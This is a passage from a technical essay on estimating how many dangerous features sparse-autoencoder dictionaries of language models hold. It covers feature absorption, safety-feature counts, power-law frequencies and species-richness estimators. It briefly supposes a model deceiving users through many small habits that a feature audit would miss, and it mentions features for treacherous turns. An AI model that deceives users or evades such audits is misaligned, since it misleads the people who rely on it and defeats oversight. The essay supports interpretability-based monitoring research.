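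Zhang and Wang describe the ideal as a one-to-one match between features and concepts. In tests on hundreds of dictionaries, they found that the features that account for the largest share of activation were harder to interpret than others and more likely to have near-duplicates. Reviewers who read only the five most active features on each text, as in the invented catch, would see many such features and might count the same concept more than once.

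#### Absorption

Splitting and combination mostly produce too many features per concept. Absorption instead causes a feature that seems to track a concept to miss some occurrences of it. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B that appeared to track words beginning with "S". It fired on most of them but not on "short", even though the model can spell that word. A separate feature for "short" fired instead.

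Chanin and colleagues showed that the "short" feature had taken over the information about the first letter. Switching the feature off greatly weakened the model's preference for the correct letter. After they removed the part of the feature's direction that represented "starts with S", switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

The cause is again the penalty on active features. Every occurrence of "short" is also an occurrence of a word beginning with "S", so one feature that represents both facts incurs a smaller penalty than two. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect in a small test with four known features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they fired independently, but absorption appeared when one fired only if another was also active. The researchers also found absorption in all of the several hundred language-model dictionaries they tested.

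A general deception feature could likewise fail to fire on insurance fraud because a narrower feature for insurance fraud has absorbed it. The deception feature would then fire less often than deception occurs. Reviewers might still count the narrower feature, but if its label were only "insurance claims", they would miss a dangerous feature and the total would be too low. Chanin and colleagues warn about absorption especially where a feature must reliably track something like deceptive behavior.

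### From 0 to 1,160 safety features in one layer

Weng and colleagues measured how much a count can vary with a dictionary's design. They trained six dictionaries on layer 17 of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, each with about 20,000 entries. Five used the output of the layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that processes each token separately. The sixth used the residual stream, the running total to which each block adds its output. The dictionaries also allowed different numbers of active features per token, from 20 to 2,000.

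To find safety features, Weng and colleagues collected queries about their four subjects and had a language model rewrite each one to remove the risky concept while changing as little else as possible. For example, one query describes an armed attack at a foot spa in which police shot a man dead, and the rewritten version describes a physical altercation in which police injure the man. A feature passed the filter if at least three quarters of the queries that activated it were originals and it fired on at least a fifth of the originals for some risk category.

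A reasoning model then wrote a description of each feature that had passed. Weng and colleagues had a model predict each feature's activity from its description, and scored the description by the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

| Location | Active features allowed per token | Share of features live | Safety features | Average label score (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP output | 20 | 89% | 366 | 0.37 |
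| MLP output | 200 | 98% | 1,160 | 0.29 |
| MLP output | 500 | 92% | 775 | 0.31 |
| MLP output | 1,000 | 95% | 264 | 0.38 |
| MLP output | 2,000 | 94% | 0 | none |
| Residual stream | 200 | 96% | 505 | 0.34 |

The number of safety features ranged from 0 to 1,160 across dictionaries of the same length for the same layer of the same model. Moving from the MLP output to the residual stream more than halved the number. The dictionary with no safety features reconstructed the activations most accurately, so good reconstruction does not show that the count is right.

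With 2,000 features active on every token, many features probably fire on both the original query and the rewritten one, and the filter removes them. The zero therefore does not mean that the model had stopped representing violence or pornography. Weng and colleagues attribute the peak at 200 to the rarity of safety concepts, which occupy a small part of the model's activation space. When few features are active, the entries cluster around a few main directions. Having more active features lets the dictionary represent the risky material in finer detail, but when too many are active, fewer entries are devoted to it.

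The counts come from a search for known categories, not a random sample, so they are weak evidence about features outside the four subjects. The dictionaries were also trained on queries and answers about those subjects, which probably raised the counts. Even a perfect random sample of labels from each dictionary would have given very different correct estimates, with 5.7% safety features in one and 1.8% in another.

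*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives some support to the idea that a dictionary has a single correct sparsity setting. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built artificial data from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. An autoencoder that allowed 11 active features recovered all 50, but one limited to five combined features that tended to fire together. Under that limit, the combined features rebuilt the data with a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true features, so training favors the combined ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most dictionaries in common use are too sparse. Their method for finding the right setting might make counts from different teams easier to compare, but it assumes that the model has a definite set of true features to recover.

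### When a singleton is a mistake

Labeling errors affect the estimates most when they change the number of singletons. Suppose five of the 20 singletons in the invented catch are harmless features mislabeled as dangerous. Without them, the Chao estimate of unseen features is 15²/(2 × 5) = 22.5 instead of 40. The estimated total falls from 80 to 57.5, because the number of features found also drops by five. The missing mass falls by only a quarter, because it is proportional to the number of singletons, while the Chao estimate is proportional to the square of that number.

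Such mistakes are probably most common among singletons. Reviewers have 20 chances to notice a wrong label on a feature that appears in 20 texts, but only one with a singleton. A false doubleton lowers the Chao estimate. If one of the five doubletons were a mistake, removing it would raise the estimated number of unseen features from 40 to 50.

The estimate is too low if reviewers miss dangerous features. If they recognized only 70% of dangerous features, regardless of frequency, the counts of singletons and doubletons would both be 30% too low, and the corrected estimate would be 40/0.7, or about 57.

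Microbiologists have faced false singletons for years. They identify microbes by reading DNA, and a single reading error can make a sequence from a common microbe look like a new species seen once. In *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, Chiu and Chao (2016) analyzed virus DNA from pig feces with 8,833 apparent species, 8,025 of them singletons. The Chao estimate of the total number of species fell from 62,057 to 10,261 after they corrected the number of singletons.

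Their correction discards the observed singletons and predicts how many there should be from the species seen two, three and four times:

*K*₁ ≈ 2*K*₂²/(3*K*₃) + 2*K*₂ · (*K*₂/(3*K*₃) − *K*₃/(4*K*₄))

The first term comes from the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument as the Chao bound, applied one count higher, and the second term corrects the bias of the first. For the pig sample, the formula gives 2,831 singletons.

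For the invented catch, with 5, 3 and 2 features seen in two, three and four texts, the formula gives 7.4 singletons instead of 20. The catch is much too small for the formula, so this result is not good evidence that more than half of the singletons are mistakes. If one of the three features seen in three texts had appeared in a fourth, the answer would be 15. *A shortcut to sample coverage standardization in metabarcoding data provides new insights* notes that the method can even give negative results on sparse data.

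Other corrections gave estimates for the pig sample ranging from 1,990 to 846,113 species. Willis, who developed one such method, concludes in *Species richness estimation with high diversity but spurious singletons* (2016) that estimating the number of species without a reliable count of singletons is "essentially impossible". In simulations with 5,000 species, the Chao estimate had a typical error of about 6 when the singleton count was correct. The error rose to 264 when false singletons doubled the count, and to 163 when excessive cleaning removed 80% of the singletons.

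Throwing out every doubtful singleton is no solution. *PCR Biases Distort Bacterial and Archaeal Community Structure in Pyrosequencing Datasets* reports that removing false species greatly improved the Chao estimate when all species were about equally common, but made it far too low when they were not. Features are very unequal in frequency, so reviewers who ignored every feature seen only once would probably also get an estimate that is far too low. The choice of software also matters. According to *Key features and guidelines for the application of microbial alpha diversity metrics*, one common program for cleaning DNA data deletes singletons and another keeps them.

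Chiu and Chao also found in simulations that the number of genuine singletons eventually fell as the sample grew, while the number of false ones kept rising. A singleton count that keeps rising can therefore be a warning sign of false singletons. This sign is less useful for a dictionary with very many rare features, because genuine singletons can keep accumulating there too.

Feature reviewers have an advantage over microbiologists because a mislabeled feature is a real entry that anyone can examine again, whereas a false species may exist only as an error in the data. Reviewing the 20 singletons and five doubletons again, with extra texts that activate them, would improve the Chao estimate more than any formula would, and would take little time compared with reading the 100,000 texts.

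### Is there a definite set to count?

All of these corrections assume that there is a true total to estimate, but a model's features may not be a countable set. The strong feature hypothesis holds that everything a model represents breaks down into features, each with its own direction and a single meaning. If this is false, a larger or better dictionary won't necessarily give a more accurate count.

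These assumptions may fail partly because concepts have no natural size. "Dog" can be one concept or a collection of breeds, and each breed can be divided further. At the extreme, a dictionary could have a separate entry for every text in its training data. The number of features that cover a continuous concept likewise depends on how finely the dictionary divides it.

A model may also act on something it does not represent explicitly. A chess program can choose a move because a search through thousands of positions favored it, without any internal variable that stands for the reason. A language model might similarly deceive users through the combined effect of many small habits, without any single feature that means "deceive the user", so someone could read every entry correctly and find no dangerous feature.

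The best reply is that a count can be useful without natural units. Microbiologists often have no agreed species to count, so they group DNA sequences that match by at least a percentage chosen in advance. Chiu and Chao call these groups "species". A different percentage would give a different total, but two laboratories that use the same one can compare their samples. Researchers can likewise compare counts of dangerous features if they use the same dictionary and the same written rule for what counts as dangerous. Leask and colleagues similarly conclude that researchers should choose a dictionary's size to suit the task.

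This reply works well for the number of dangerous entries in one dictionary, which a random sample can estimate without any theory of what features are. It also works for the rate at which unseen entries fire on a given kind of text. It does not justify an estimate of how many dangerous concepts the model has, because that number may not exist apart from a choice of dictionary. It also does not address the point about chess, because the model might be able to deceive even if a count of zero deception features were correct.

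## How unequal are the firing frequencies of features?

The Chao bound of 80 dangerous features for the invented catch is far below the true number if many unseen features are much rarer than the singletons. Measurements consistently show that a few dictionary features fire constantly and most fire rarely. These measurements are least reliable for the rarest features, which matter most for the bound.

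### Power laws, Zipf's law and the lognormal

To draw a rank–frequency curve, one sorts the features from most to least common and plots each one's firing frequency against its rank, usually with logarithmic scales on both axes. If the result is a straight line, the frequencies follow a power law:

*p*(*r*) = *C*/*r*^*s*

Here *p*(*r*) is the frequency of the feature at rank *r*, *C* is the frequency of the most common feature, and *s* is the rank exponent, which sets how steeply the line falls. Suppose the most common feature fires on 10% of tokens. With *s* = 2, the tenth most common fires on 0.1% of tokens and the thousandth on one token in 10 million. With *s* = 1, the tenth fires on 1% of tokens, and the frequency doesn't fall to one token in 10 million until the millionth feature.

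A power law with *s* near 1 is called Zipf's law and is best known for describing word frequencies. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) reports an exponent of 1.08 for human-written text.

The tail index, α = 1/*s*, measures how quickly the number of features grows as rarer ones are included. Solving the power law for the rank shows that (*C*/*x*)^α features have a frequency of at least *x*. Dividing *x* by 10 therefore multiplies their number by 10^α, which is 10 for *s* = 1 and about 3.2 for *s* = 2. If *s* is below 1 (α above 1), the frequencies of an infinite list would add up to infinity, but a finite dictionary can still have such an exponent.

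Other authors use α differently. *Language-Statistical Analysis of Neural Audio Codec Tokens* (2026), for example, uses it for 1 + 1/*s*, which is about 2 for words.

In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the frequency follows a bell curve. Suppose the median feature fires on one token in 100,000 and one standard deviation is a factor of ten. About 68% of features then fire between once per 10,000 tokens and once per million, and only 2% fire less than once per 10 million. Lowering the threshold from one in 100,000 to one in a million increases the number of features above it by 68%. The next tenfold step increases it by 16%, and the one after that by 2%. A lognormal therefore has no constant tail index, and lowering the threshold further soon adds almost no features.

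### Two descriptions of OpenAI's dictionaries

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained dictionaries at OpenAI for GPT-2 small and GPT-4, the largest with 16 million entries. They counted firings over 15 million tokens and found that the distribution of log frequency was roughly bell-shaped, as in a lognormal. A few features were extremely common. In the GPT-2 dictionaries, the two most common features tracked a token's position in the text and were active on about 40% and 35% of tokens.

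Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, examined dictionaries that the OpenAI team had published and described them with Zipf's law instead. The fitted curve accounted for 98.2% of the variation overall (R² = 0.982) and for 99.6% between ranks 100 and 20,000. It has the form

*p*(*r*) ∝ 1/(*r* + β)^*s*

with *s* about 1.0 and β about 6.8 for activations the size of GPT-2's. The offset β flattens the top of the curve, so the most common feature is only about twice as common as the tenth instead of ten times. Further down it hardly matters. Beyond rank 20,000, features fired less often than the curve predicts.

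The two descriptions are easy to reconcile for all but the rarest features. Under a pure power law, each tenfold drop in frequency adds more features than the one before. Under a lognormal, the number added also rises at first, but then peaks and declines. In the lognormal example above, the rank–frequency curve is about as steep as Zipf's law among the most common 2% of features, nearly three times as steep at the median, and eight times as steep where only 16% of features are rarer. A lognormal would therefore produce a sharp drop at the end of an apparently Zipfian curve, but a power law that breaks off for some other reason would look similar.

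Ayonrinde also tested whether a dictionary works better when its features fire at unequal frequencies. In this design, the researcher fixes in advance how many tokens each feature may fire on. Setting those numbers by Zipf's law recovered over 10% more of the language model's performance than giving every feature the same number. (The measure, loss recovered, compares the model's predictions before and after the dictionary's reconstruction replaces its activations.) This is good evidence that useful features differ greatly in frequency, but it doesn't show the shape of the tail, because the test compared Zipf's law only with complete equality.

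### Exponents from other dictionaries

Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the clearest exponents for a language model. They trained dictionaries with about 16,000, 32,000 and 65,000 entries on the second layer of Gemma 2 2B, with 64, 128 and 256 active features per token, then counted how often each feature fired on 100,000 new tokens. In the middle of the curve, *s* was between 1.00 and 1.20 (R² between 0.868 and 0.887), which corresponds to a tail index between 0.83 and 1. The larger dictionaries had slightly gentler slopes.

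The rarest features again fell well below the line. The small sample cannot fully explain this, because under an exact Zipf's law even the rarest feature of the largest dictionary would fire on more than 30 of the 100,000 tokens. But a sample of that size cannot show how far the frequencies fall, since most features that fire once in a million tokens, and nearly all that fire once in 10 million, would not fire in it at all.

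A high R² on logarithmic scales is also weak evidence for a power law, since several other curves are nearly straight on those scales over part of their range. A better test is to fit the competing curves to the same data and compare them. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* does this for words and finds that a power law fits better than a lognormal or an exponential. None of the studies of dictionary features described here reports such a comparison.

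Even for words, an exponent fitted to one part of the curve can be wrong for another. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) cites measurements from many languages in which the tail index is about 1 for common words but about 0.7 for words with frequencies between one in a million and one in 100 million. Across that range, the number of words would grow 100-fold with an index of 1 but only 25-fold with 0.7, so extending the fit for common words would overestimate the number of rare ones fourfold.

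Larger dictionaries have rarer features. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) describes 256 dictionaries trained on Llama 3.1 8B, half with about 32,000 entries and half with about 131,000. In the layers plotted, the whole distribution of firing frequencies was lower in the wider dictionaries. Much of this shift follows from allowing 50 active features per token at both sizes, which means the average feature fires on one token in 655 in the narrow dictionaries and one in 2,621 in the wide ones. An exponent estimated from a small dictionary may therefore be of little use for one with millions of entries.

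The smallest dictionaries contain hardly any rare features. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared dictionaries of 4,096 features for Pythia-70M, a very small language model, over 128,000 tokens. Even the features with no close match in a reference dictionary had a median frequency of 0.8% to 1.0%, compared with 2.5% or more for those with one.

#### Newer measurements

Several measurements from 2026 come from models that do not write text. In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied retrieval models, which convert queries and documents into numbers so that a search engine can match them. They trained dictionaries of 32,768 features, with 16 active per token, and counted how often each feature occurred in MS MARCO, a large collection of web passages. The frequencies were roughly Zipfian. A group of features was extremely common, and below that group frequency fell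 less steeply with rank than it does for words. The paper gives no exponent, but a gentler slope would mean a higher tail index than for words.

Han, Park and Seo (2026), in *Visual Words Meet BM25*, found steeper curves for images. They trained one dictionary of 18,432 features on general photographs and applied it unchanged to seven specialized collections, such as birds, cars and food. The exponent ranged from 1.20 to 2.32 (R² between 0.917 and 0.973), so the tail index ranged from 0.43 to 0.83. They call these features more heavy-tailed than words, meaning that the frequencies are more unequal. But a steeper slope gives a lower tail index, which means fewer rare features.

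The dictionary was the same each time, so the exponent must also depend on the inputs. A tail index estimated from web pages may be wrong for conversations or agent tasks. Han and colleagues also kept only the 16 strongest of the roughly 3,100 features active on each image, and between 527 and 3,240 features appeared in each collection. The reviewers in the invented catch apply a similar filter by reading only the five most active features on each text. The catch would therefore have its own exponent, which could not be estimated from a count of all firings.

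| Study | Model | Entries | Firings counted on | Shape | Tail index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-2 small and GPT-4 | Up to 16 million | 15 million tokens | Roughly lognormal | Not constant |
| Ayonrinde | GPT-2 small | More than 20,000 | About 100 million tokens | Zipfian to rank 20,000, then lower | About 1 |
| Peter and Søgaard | Gemma 2 2B | 16,000 to 65,000 | 100,000 tokens | Power law in the middle, then steeper | 0.83 to 1 |
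| Clavié and colleagues | Text retrieval models | 32,768 | MS MARCO passages | Roughly Zipfian, less steep than words | Not given |
| Han and colleagues | An image model | 18,432 | Seven image collections | Power law | 0.43 to 0.83 |

Zhang and Wang measured inequality in another way across hundreds of language-model dictionaries with 4,000 to 128,000 features. In the median dictionary, the ten most frequently firing features supplied 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and in some they supplied over 30%. These shares show how dominant the most common features are, but not how often the rarest ones fire.

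Other papers assume a power law instead of measuring one. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) bases its theory on a rank exponent above 1. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, gave 16,384 artificial features a rank exponent of 0.5, which corresponds to a tail index of 2, twice the highest value in the table. Their rarest feature has a base frequency of one sample in 2,000. The average live feature in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary is at least 20 times as rare, so this benchmark does not test methods on the features that are hardest to find.

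### Why the tail is the worst-measured part

Most features in a large dictionary fire rarely, and together they account for little of its activity. If the 12 million live features of the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary followed Zipf's law exactly, the rarer six million would account for only about 4% of all firings. A curve could describe the other 96% of firings perfectly and still be wrong about the rarer half of the features, which are the ones a search through texts is most likely to miss.

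The most basic problem is having too few test tokens to measure rare features. The relative error of a count is about one divided by its square root, so measuring a frequency to within 20% takes about 25 firings, or 250 million tokens for a feature that fires once in 10 million. The 15 million tokens that Gao and colleagues used would contain one or two firings of such a feature. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026) describes a dictionary of 8,192 features for a model of patients' disease histories. In that dictionary, 480 features never fired and another 545 fired fewer than ten times, too few to measure their frequencies well. The paper leaves both groups, an eighth of the dictionary, out of its summary statistics.

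Sorting features by observed counts adds another error. If a thousand features all have a true frequency of one in 100,000, then in a sample of 100,000 tokens about 370 will not fire, another 370 will fire once, and a few will fire four times or more. The sorted counts would show a steep decline even though the features are equally common.

The rule for dead features removes many of the rarest features, and its cutoff varies between studies. He et al. considered a dictionary satisfactory if about 10% of its features stayed silent over 100,000 tokens. These silent features include both very rare features and failures of training. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) uses a cutoff of a million tokens for a speech model and finds no dead features among 4,096.

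The full list of Claude 3 Sonnet features clearly does not follow Zipf's law. If all 34 million entries followed it and 100 to 300 were active on each token, between 0.1% and 6% of them would never fire over 10 million tokens. In fact, 65% never fired. Either most of these entries failed in training or the frequencies of the rarest features fall much faster than Zipf's law predicts, and counting firings cannot distinguish between these explanations.

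Some training methods change the tail of rare features. Gao and colleagues flagged any feature that had not fired for about 10 million tokens and also trained it to help rebuild whatever the active features had missed. Together with a better starting point for training, this left only 7% of the largest dictionary dead, compared with up to 90% in tests without such measures. The extra training also keeps pushing features that fire less than once in 10 million tokens to fire more, so Gao and colleagues describe that frequency as in some sense the minimum. The left side of their bell curve may partly reflect this extra training.

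Ayonrinde's method gives extra training to features that are still alive but are among the rarest quarter and fire less than 60% as often as the fitted Zipf curve predicts. In the version that fixes each feature's number of tokens, the researcher makes the frequencies Zipfian during training, so finding a power law in the resulting dictionary would be circular.

Fixing the number of active features per token also fixes their average frequency, which is 32/4,096, or 0.78%, for the speech model. A weakly active feature may then count as silent on a token only because others are stronger there. After training, He and colleagues avoided this by replacing the fixed number with a threshold that each feature passes or fails independently. A feature's frequency can therefore depend on which version of the dictionary a team uses.

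Which of these problems matter depends on the question. Someone counting features in one finished dictionary needs only more test tokens, because they can treat the effects of training as real properties of its entries. Applying that dictionary's tail index to another dictionary, or to the concepts in the model, also requires asking how much of the tail the training method created.

### Are dangerous features rarer than others?

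None of these studies reports how often dangerous features fire. Gao and colleagues quickly found features for profanity and child sexual content in a GPT-2 dictionary with 131,072 entries. He and colleagues describe 36 features, drawn from three dictionaries, about wars, pandemics, disasters and other threats to humanity, but neither paper gives the features' firing frequencies.

Features for particular weapons are probably rarer than average and broad features for lying probably are not, but this is a guess. Few texts discuss how to culture a pathogen, so a feature for that subject probably fires very rarely on ordinary web pages. But deception, crime and war are common subjects in novels and newspapers, so a general feature for any of them could fire fairly often. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the features for treacherous turns and for biding one's time responded to quite ordinary passages about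 business and revenge.

If danger has nothing to do with frequency, the exponent for all features also applies to the dangerous ones. Suppose one feature in 1,000 is dangerous, at random. The *j*-th most common dangerous feature then has a rank of about 1,000*j* in the whole dictionary, and its frequency is about

*C*/(1,000*j*)^*s* = (*C*/1,000^*s*)/*j*^*s*

This is a power law with the same *s* and so the same tail index. If dangerous features are instead concentrated among the rare ones, their tail is heavier than the dictionary's, and a team using the dictionary's exponent would expect too few unseen dangerous features.

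A team could test this by counting how often known dangerous features and randomly chosen features fire on the same text. But the known ones may not be typical, because researchers usually find them by searching for dangers they already have in mind. A random sample would avoid that bias but would contain very few dangerous features. The hypothetical sample of 12,000 entries had three, far too few to fit a curve.

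## What happens to the estimates when most features are rare?

The Chao bound, like every estimate of the total, can be far too low because many very rare features can exist without any of them firing in the sample. Suppose the dictionary behind the invented catch also contains 1,000 dangerous features that each fire on one text in a billion. In 100,000 texts, they would fire 0.1 times in total on average, so there is about a 90% chance (e^(−0.1)) that the reviewers would see none of them and calculate the same estimates as before. But in a billion texts, about 630 of the extra features would fire at least once.

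Haegeman, Hamelin and colleagues (2013), in *Robust estimation of microbial diversity in theory and in practice*, made the same point with a soil sample from Brazil that contained 26,079 individual microbes of 2,880 species. They constructed three imaginary communities, with 10,000, 100,000 and a million species, that all fit the sample. The communities differ only in how many rare species share the last 0.5% of individuals. At every sample size up to the real one, all three would yield practically the same number of species. They counted a species as rare if the sample would contain, on average, less than a fiftieth of one individual. For the invented catch, that means features that fire on fewer than one text in five million.

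### Why more data of the same kind may not help

A quantity is non-identifiable if different values of it lead to the same distribution of data, so even unlimited data of that kind would not show which value is correct. *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (Link, 2003) showed that the size of an animal population is non-identifiable when some animals are easier to catch than others. Reasonable models can predict essentially the same observations from populations of very different sizes.

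The examples in Link (2004), *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models*, show how this happens. Suppose ecologists set traps on six occasions and record how often they catch each animal. In one population, the chance of catching an animal on any one occasion is spread evenly between about 1% and 76%. In another, each animal's chance is 16%, 45% or 69%. Among the animals caught at least once, the expected shares caught once, twice and so on are the same in both populations. But for every 100 animals caught, the first population has 22 that were never caught and the second has 15. Animals that are almost impossible to catch don't explain the difference, since every animal in both populations has at least a 5% chance of being caught at some point.

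Let *p* be an animal's chance of being caught on one occasion. With *T* occasions, the expected counts depend only on the averages of *p*, *p*², and so on up to *p*^*T*. If all these averages are larger in one population than in another by the same factor, the observed shares are the same but the numbers of unseen animals differ. In another of Link's examples, with five occasions, two standard distributions of *p* give almost the same shares, but one implies 83 unseen animals per 100 caught and the other implies 156.

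Reviewers could create this problem by reading their texts in five batches and recording only how many batches each feature appeared in. Forty known features could then imply 33 unseen ones under the first curve and 62 under the second. Recording 100,000 texts separately fixes many more averages and makes exact ties much harder to construct, but near ties can still cause the same problem, as the 1,000 extra features show.

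A similar problem affects estimates based on overlapping lists, such as police and hospital records of the same hidden population. *On the Identifiability of Latent Class Models for Multiple-Systems Estimation* (2020) studies a method that sorts people into classes with different chances of appearing on each list. The method's family of models is non-identifiable if twice the number of classes exceeds the number of lists. One published application used ten classes with three lists.

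In *Estimating the number of classes*, Mao and Lindsay (2007) prove that, under the Poisson model behind the Good–Toulmin forecast, the exact expected shares of singletons, doubletons and so on determine the number of unseen species. But they also prove that an arbitrarily small change in those shares can correspond to an arbitrarily large change in the number unseen, and a real sample never gives the shares exactly. No method can therefore both guarantee 95% coverage and always give a finite upper limit. For example, if there are 80 dangerous features and a search finds half of them on average, Mao and Lindsay's inequality implies that any valid 95% upper limit on the total must be infinite at least 60% of the time.

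The total number of dangerous features cannot exceed the dictionary's number of live entries. For a dictionary with 12 million live entries, however, that leaves a range from 80 to 12 million, which is too wide to be very useful.

### What remains of the lower bound

Mao and Lindsay quote I. J. Good as writing, "I don't believe it is usually possible to estimate the number of species." Good added that one can find only a suitable lower bound.

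Link went further, concluding that without strong assumptions we can learn essentially nothing about the number of unseen animals from the counts of observed ones. Mao (2008), in *On the Nonidentifiability of Population Sizes*, calls this too pessimistic, because the data still support a lower bound. If researchers have met 20,000 people in Los Angeles who inject drugs, it helps health officials to know with 95% confidence that there are at least 30,000, even if the only upper limit is the city's population. This seems right for dangerous features too, since a lower bound of 80 after finding 40 is a good reason to keep searching.

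Farcomeni and Tardella (2009), in *Identifiability of Population Size from Capture-Recapture Data with Heterogeneous Detection Probabilities*, argue that Link's result concerns only the shares among animals already caught, and that a likelihood that also includes the unknown total overcomes the problem. The gain is probably small for feature counts, because Mao and Lindsay also account for the number of species caught and find that this number adds only a little information about the total.

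Mao and Lindsay derive a whole series of lower bounds, of which Chao's is the first. Each later bound is closer to the truth on average but less stable. If *m*ᵢ stands for *i*! · *K*ᵢ, the second bound is

*K*₀ ≥ (*m*₁²*m*₄ − 2*m*₁*m*₂*m*₃ + *m*₂³) / (*m*₂*m*₄ − *m*₃²)

For the invented catch, the four *m*'s are 20, 10, 18 and 48, which give 83 unseen features instead of Chao's 40. But if one of the three features that appeared in three texts had appeared in a fourth, the answer would be 43. The second bound is more useful for larger catches. In Mao and Lindsay's data on 1,825 genes, it raises the estimated minimum from about 5,900 to about 7,400.

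### The Chao estimate under a power law

If firing frequencies follow a power law with tail index α, the number of features found, *S*, grows in proportion to *n*^α. Each further text then adds α*S*/*n* new features on average. By the Good–Turing estimator, the same quantity is *K*₁/*n*, so

*K*₁ ≈ α*S*

The number of doubletons follows from a similar argument. Singletons also grow in proportion to *n*^α, so each text adds a net α*K*₁/*n* of them. New features add *K*₁/*n* singletons per text, and second meetings turn 2*K*₂/*n* of the old ones into doubletons. Setting the net change equal to the difference gives α*K*₁ = *K*₁ − 2*K*₂, and therefore

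*K*₂ ≈ α(1 − α)*S*/2

The Chao estimate of the total is then

*S* + *K*₁²/(2*K*₂) ≈ *S* + α*S*/(1 − α) = *S*/(1 − α)

Under a power law, the estimate is a fixed multiple of the number already found at every sample size, so it keeps rising as the search continues and does not converge to a total.

The counts in the invented example fit a power law with α = 20/40 = 0.5 very well. The law predicts five doubletons, exactly the number found, and 2.5 and 1.6 features in three and four texts, where the reviewers found three and two. The Chao estimate is twice the number of features found, or 80. But if the power law continues, reviewers will have found 40 × 4^0.5 = 80 dangerous features after four times as many texts, and the estimate will have risen to 160. After about 18 times as much data, the number found would exceed even 168, the upper end of the confidence interval around the original estimate.

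With a higher tail index, the estimate is a larger multiple of *S*, but further searching still finds more features than estimated. For α = 0.83, the lowest value that Peter and Søgaard's slopes imply for Gemma 2 2B, the estimate is about six times the number found, and the search exceeds it after using about 8.5 times as much data.

The bound is still true, since there are at least 80 features in all these cases, but it is a mistake to read it as an estimate of the total. Reviewers can recalculate the bound as they read. If it keeps rising in step with the number of features found, it is not approaching a total.

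### Forecasts from the tail index

The same growth law gives a forecast. If a further search is *t* times as long as the first, the number of features found by the end is

*S*(1 + *t*)^α

and the number of new ones is this minus *S*. The only unknown is α. Eriksson recommends estimating it as *K*₁/*S*, the share of features that are singletons. Corbet had already noticed that this share seemed to stay constant as the butterfly collection grew.

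Favaro and Naulet (2021), in *Near-optimal estimation of the unseen under regularly varying tail populations*, use the whole table of counts. They start from a random model that generates power-law frequencies and choose the α that makes the observed counts most probable. If *C*ₖ is the number of features that appeared in at least *k* texts, this α solves

α*C*₂/(1 − α) + α*C*₃/(2 − α) + α*C*₄/(3 − α) + … = *S* − 1

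For the invented catch, the solution is about 0.53, close to the 0.5 from the simple ratio.

Both methods have guarantees that hold even if the random model is false. The guarantees require the number of features with frequency above *x* to approach a constant times *x*^(−α) quickly enough as *x* becomes small. Under that condition, Favaro and Naulet prove that the squared error of their estimate of α shrinks about as fast as log *n*/*n*^α. Their forecast remains reliable in large samples as long as the logarithm of *t* is small compared with *n*^(α/2)/√(log *n*), and they show that, apart from logarithmic factors, no method can forecast reliably for larger *t*. Without the power law, *t* can grow only about as fast as log *n*.

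Eriksson proves nearly the same guarantee for the simple ratio and extends it to texts that contain several features. The extension is useful for dictionaries, but the formula for confidence intervals still assumes at most one dangerous feature per text.

In simulations where the power law held, Favaro and Naulet drew 1,000 observations from a distribution with α = 0.5 and forecast how many new species a search 40 times as long would find. The true number was about 746. Their forecast was typically off by 15% of that number, compared with 95% for the best of three smoothed Good–Toulmin estimators. The error was 3% with α = 0.8 and 56% with α = 0.2, though in the latter case there were only about eight new species to find. Heavier tails make the forecast more accurate because they produce more singletons.

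Balocchi and colleagues describe a Bayesian version based on the Pitman–Yor process, a prior with the tail index and a second parameter, θ. It gives the probability that the next meeting is with a new feature as

(θ + α*S*)/(θ + number of meetings)

With θ = 0 and α = 0.5, this is 20/286 for the invented catch, the same as the Good–Turing estimate. Balocchi and colleagues prove that, if the model is correct, estimates of α converge to its true value as the sample grows, but estimates of θ do not. They therefore advise caution with conclusions that depend on θ.

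#### One hundred times the data

If the reviewers extend the invented search to 10 million texts, 100 times the data, and α is 0.5, they should expect to have found 40 × 100^0.5 = 400 dangerous features in total. Favaro and Naulet's α of 0.53 raises this to about 460. But 40 features are too few to estimate α precisely. If each one had an even chance of being a singleton, an approximate 95% interval for α would run from 0.35 to 0.65, and the forecast would range from 200 to 800. Eriksson's variance formula gives a standard error of about 144 features, which produces a similarly wide interval of about 120 to 680.

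These intervals allow for chance but assume that the power law is right. The forecast also goes about as far ahead as the theory permits, or a little further, since *n*^(α/2) is 4.1 for 286 meetings and α = 0.5, while the natural logarithm of *t* = 99 is 4.6.

### If the tail ends early

A more serious risk is that the frequencies follow a power law only down to a certain point. Suppose the dictionary in the invented example has exactly 200 dangerous features. Their frequencies follow the power law that fits the observed features, down to the rarest, which fires on about one text in eight million. If the power law had continued past that point, the even rarer features would have supplied only 2.5 of the 40 observed features on average, nearly all of them singletons. Their absence would go unnoticed, because the number of singletons varies by more than that by chance. But 100 times the data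 would turn up about 188 features, less than half of the 400 forecast.

A lognormal distribution of frequencies can mislead reviewers just as badly. Suppose there are 187 dangerous features, with a median frequency of one text in 1.4 million and a standard deviation of a factor of ten. A search of 100,000 texts would find about 39 of them on average, including 20 singletons and seven doubletons, so the invented example of 40 features, 20 singletons and five doubletons would be an ordinary result. With 100 times the data, reviewers would find about 155 features, and the power-law forecast would be 2.6 times too high.

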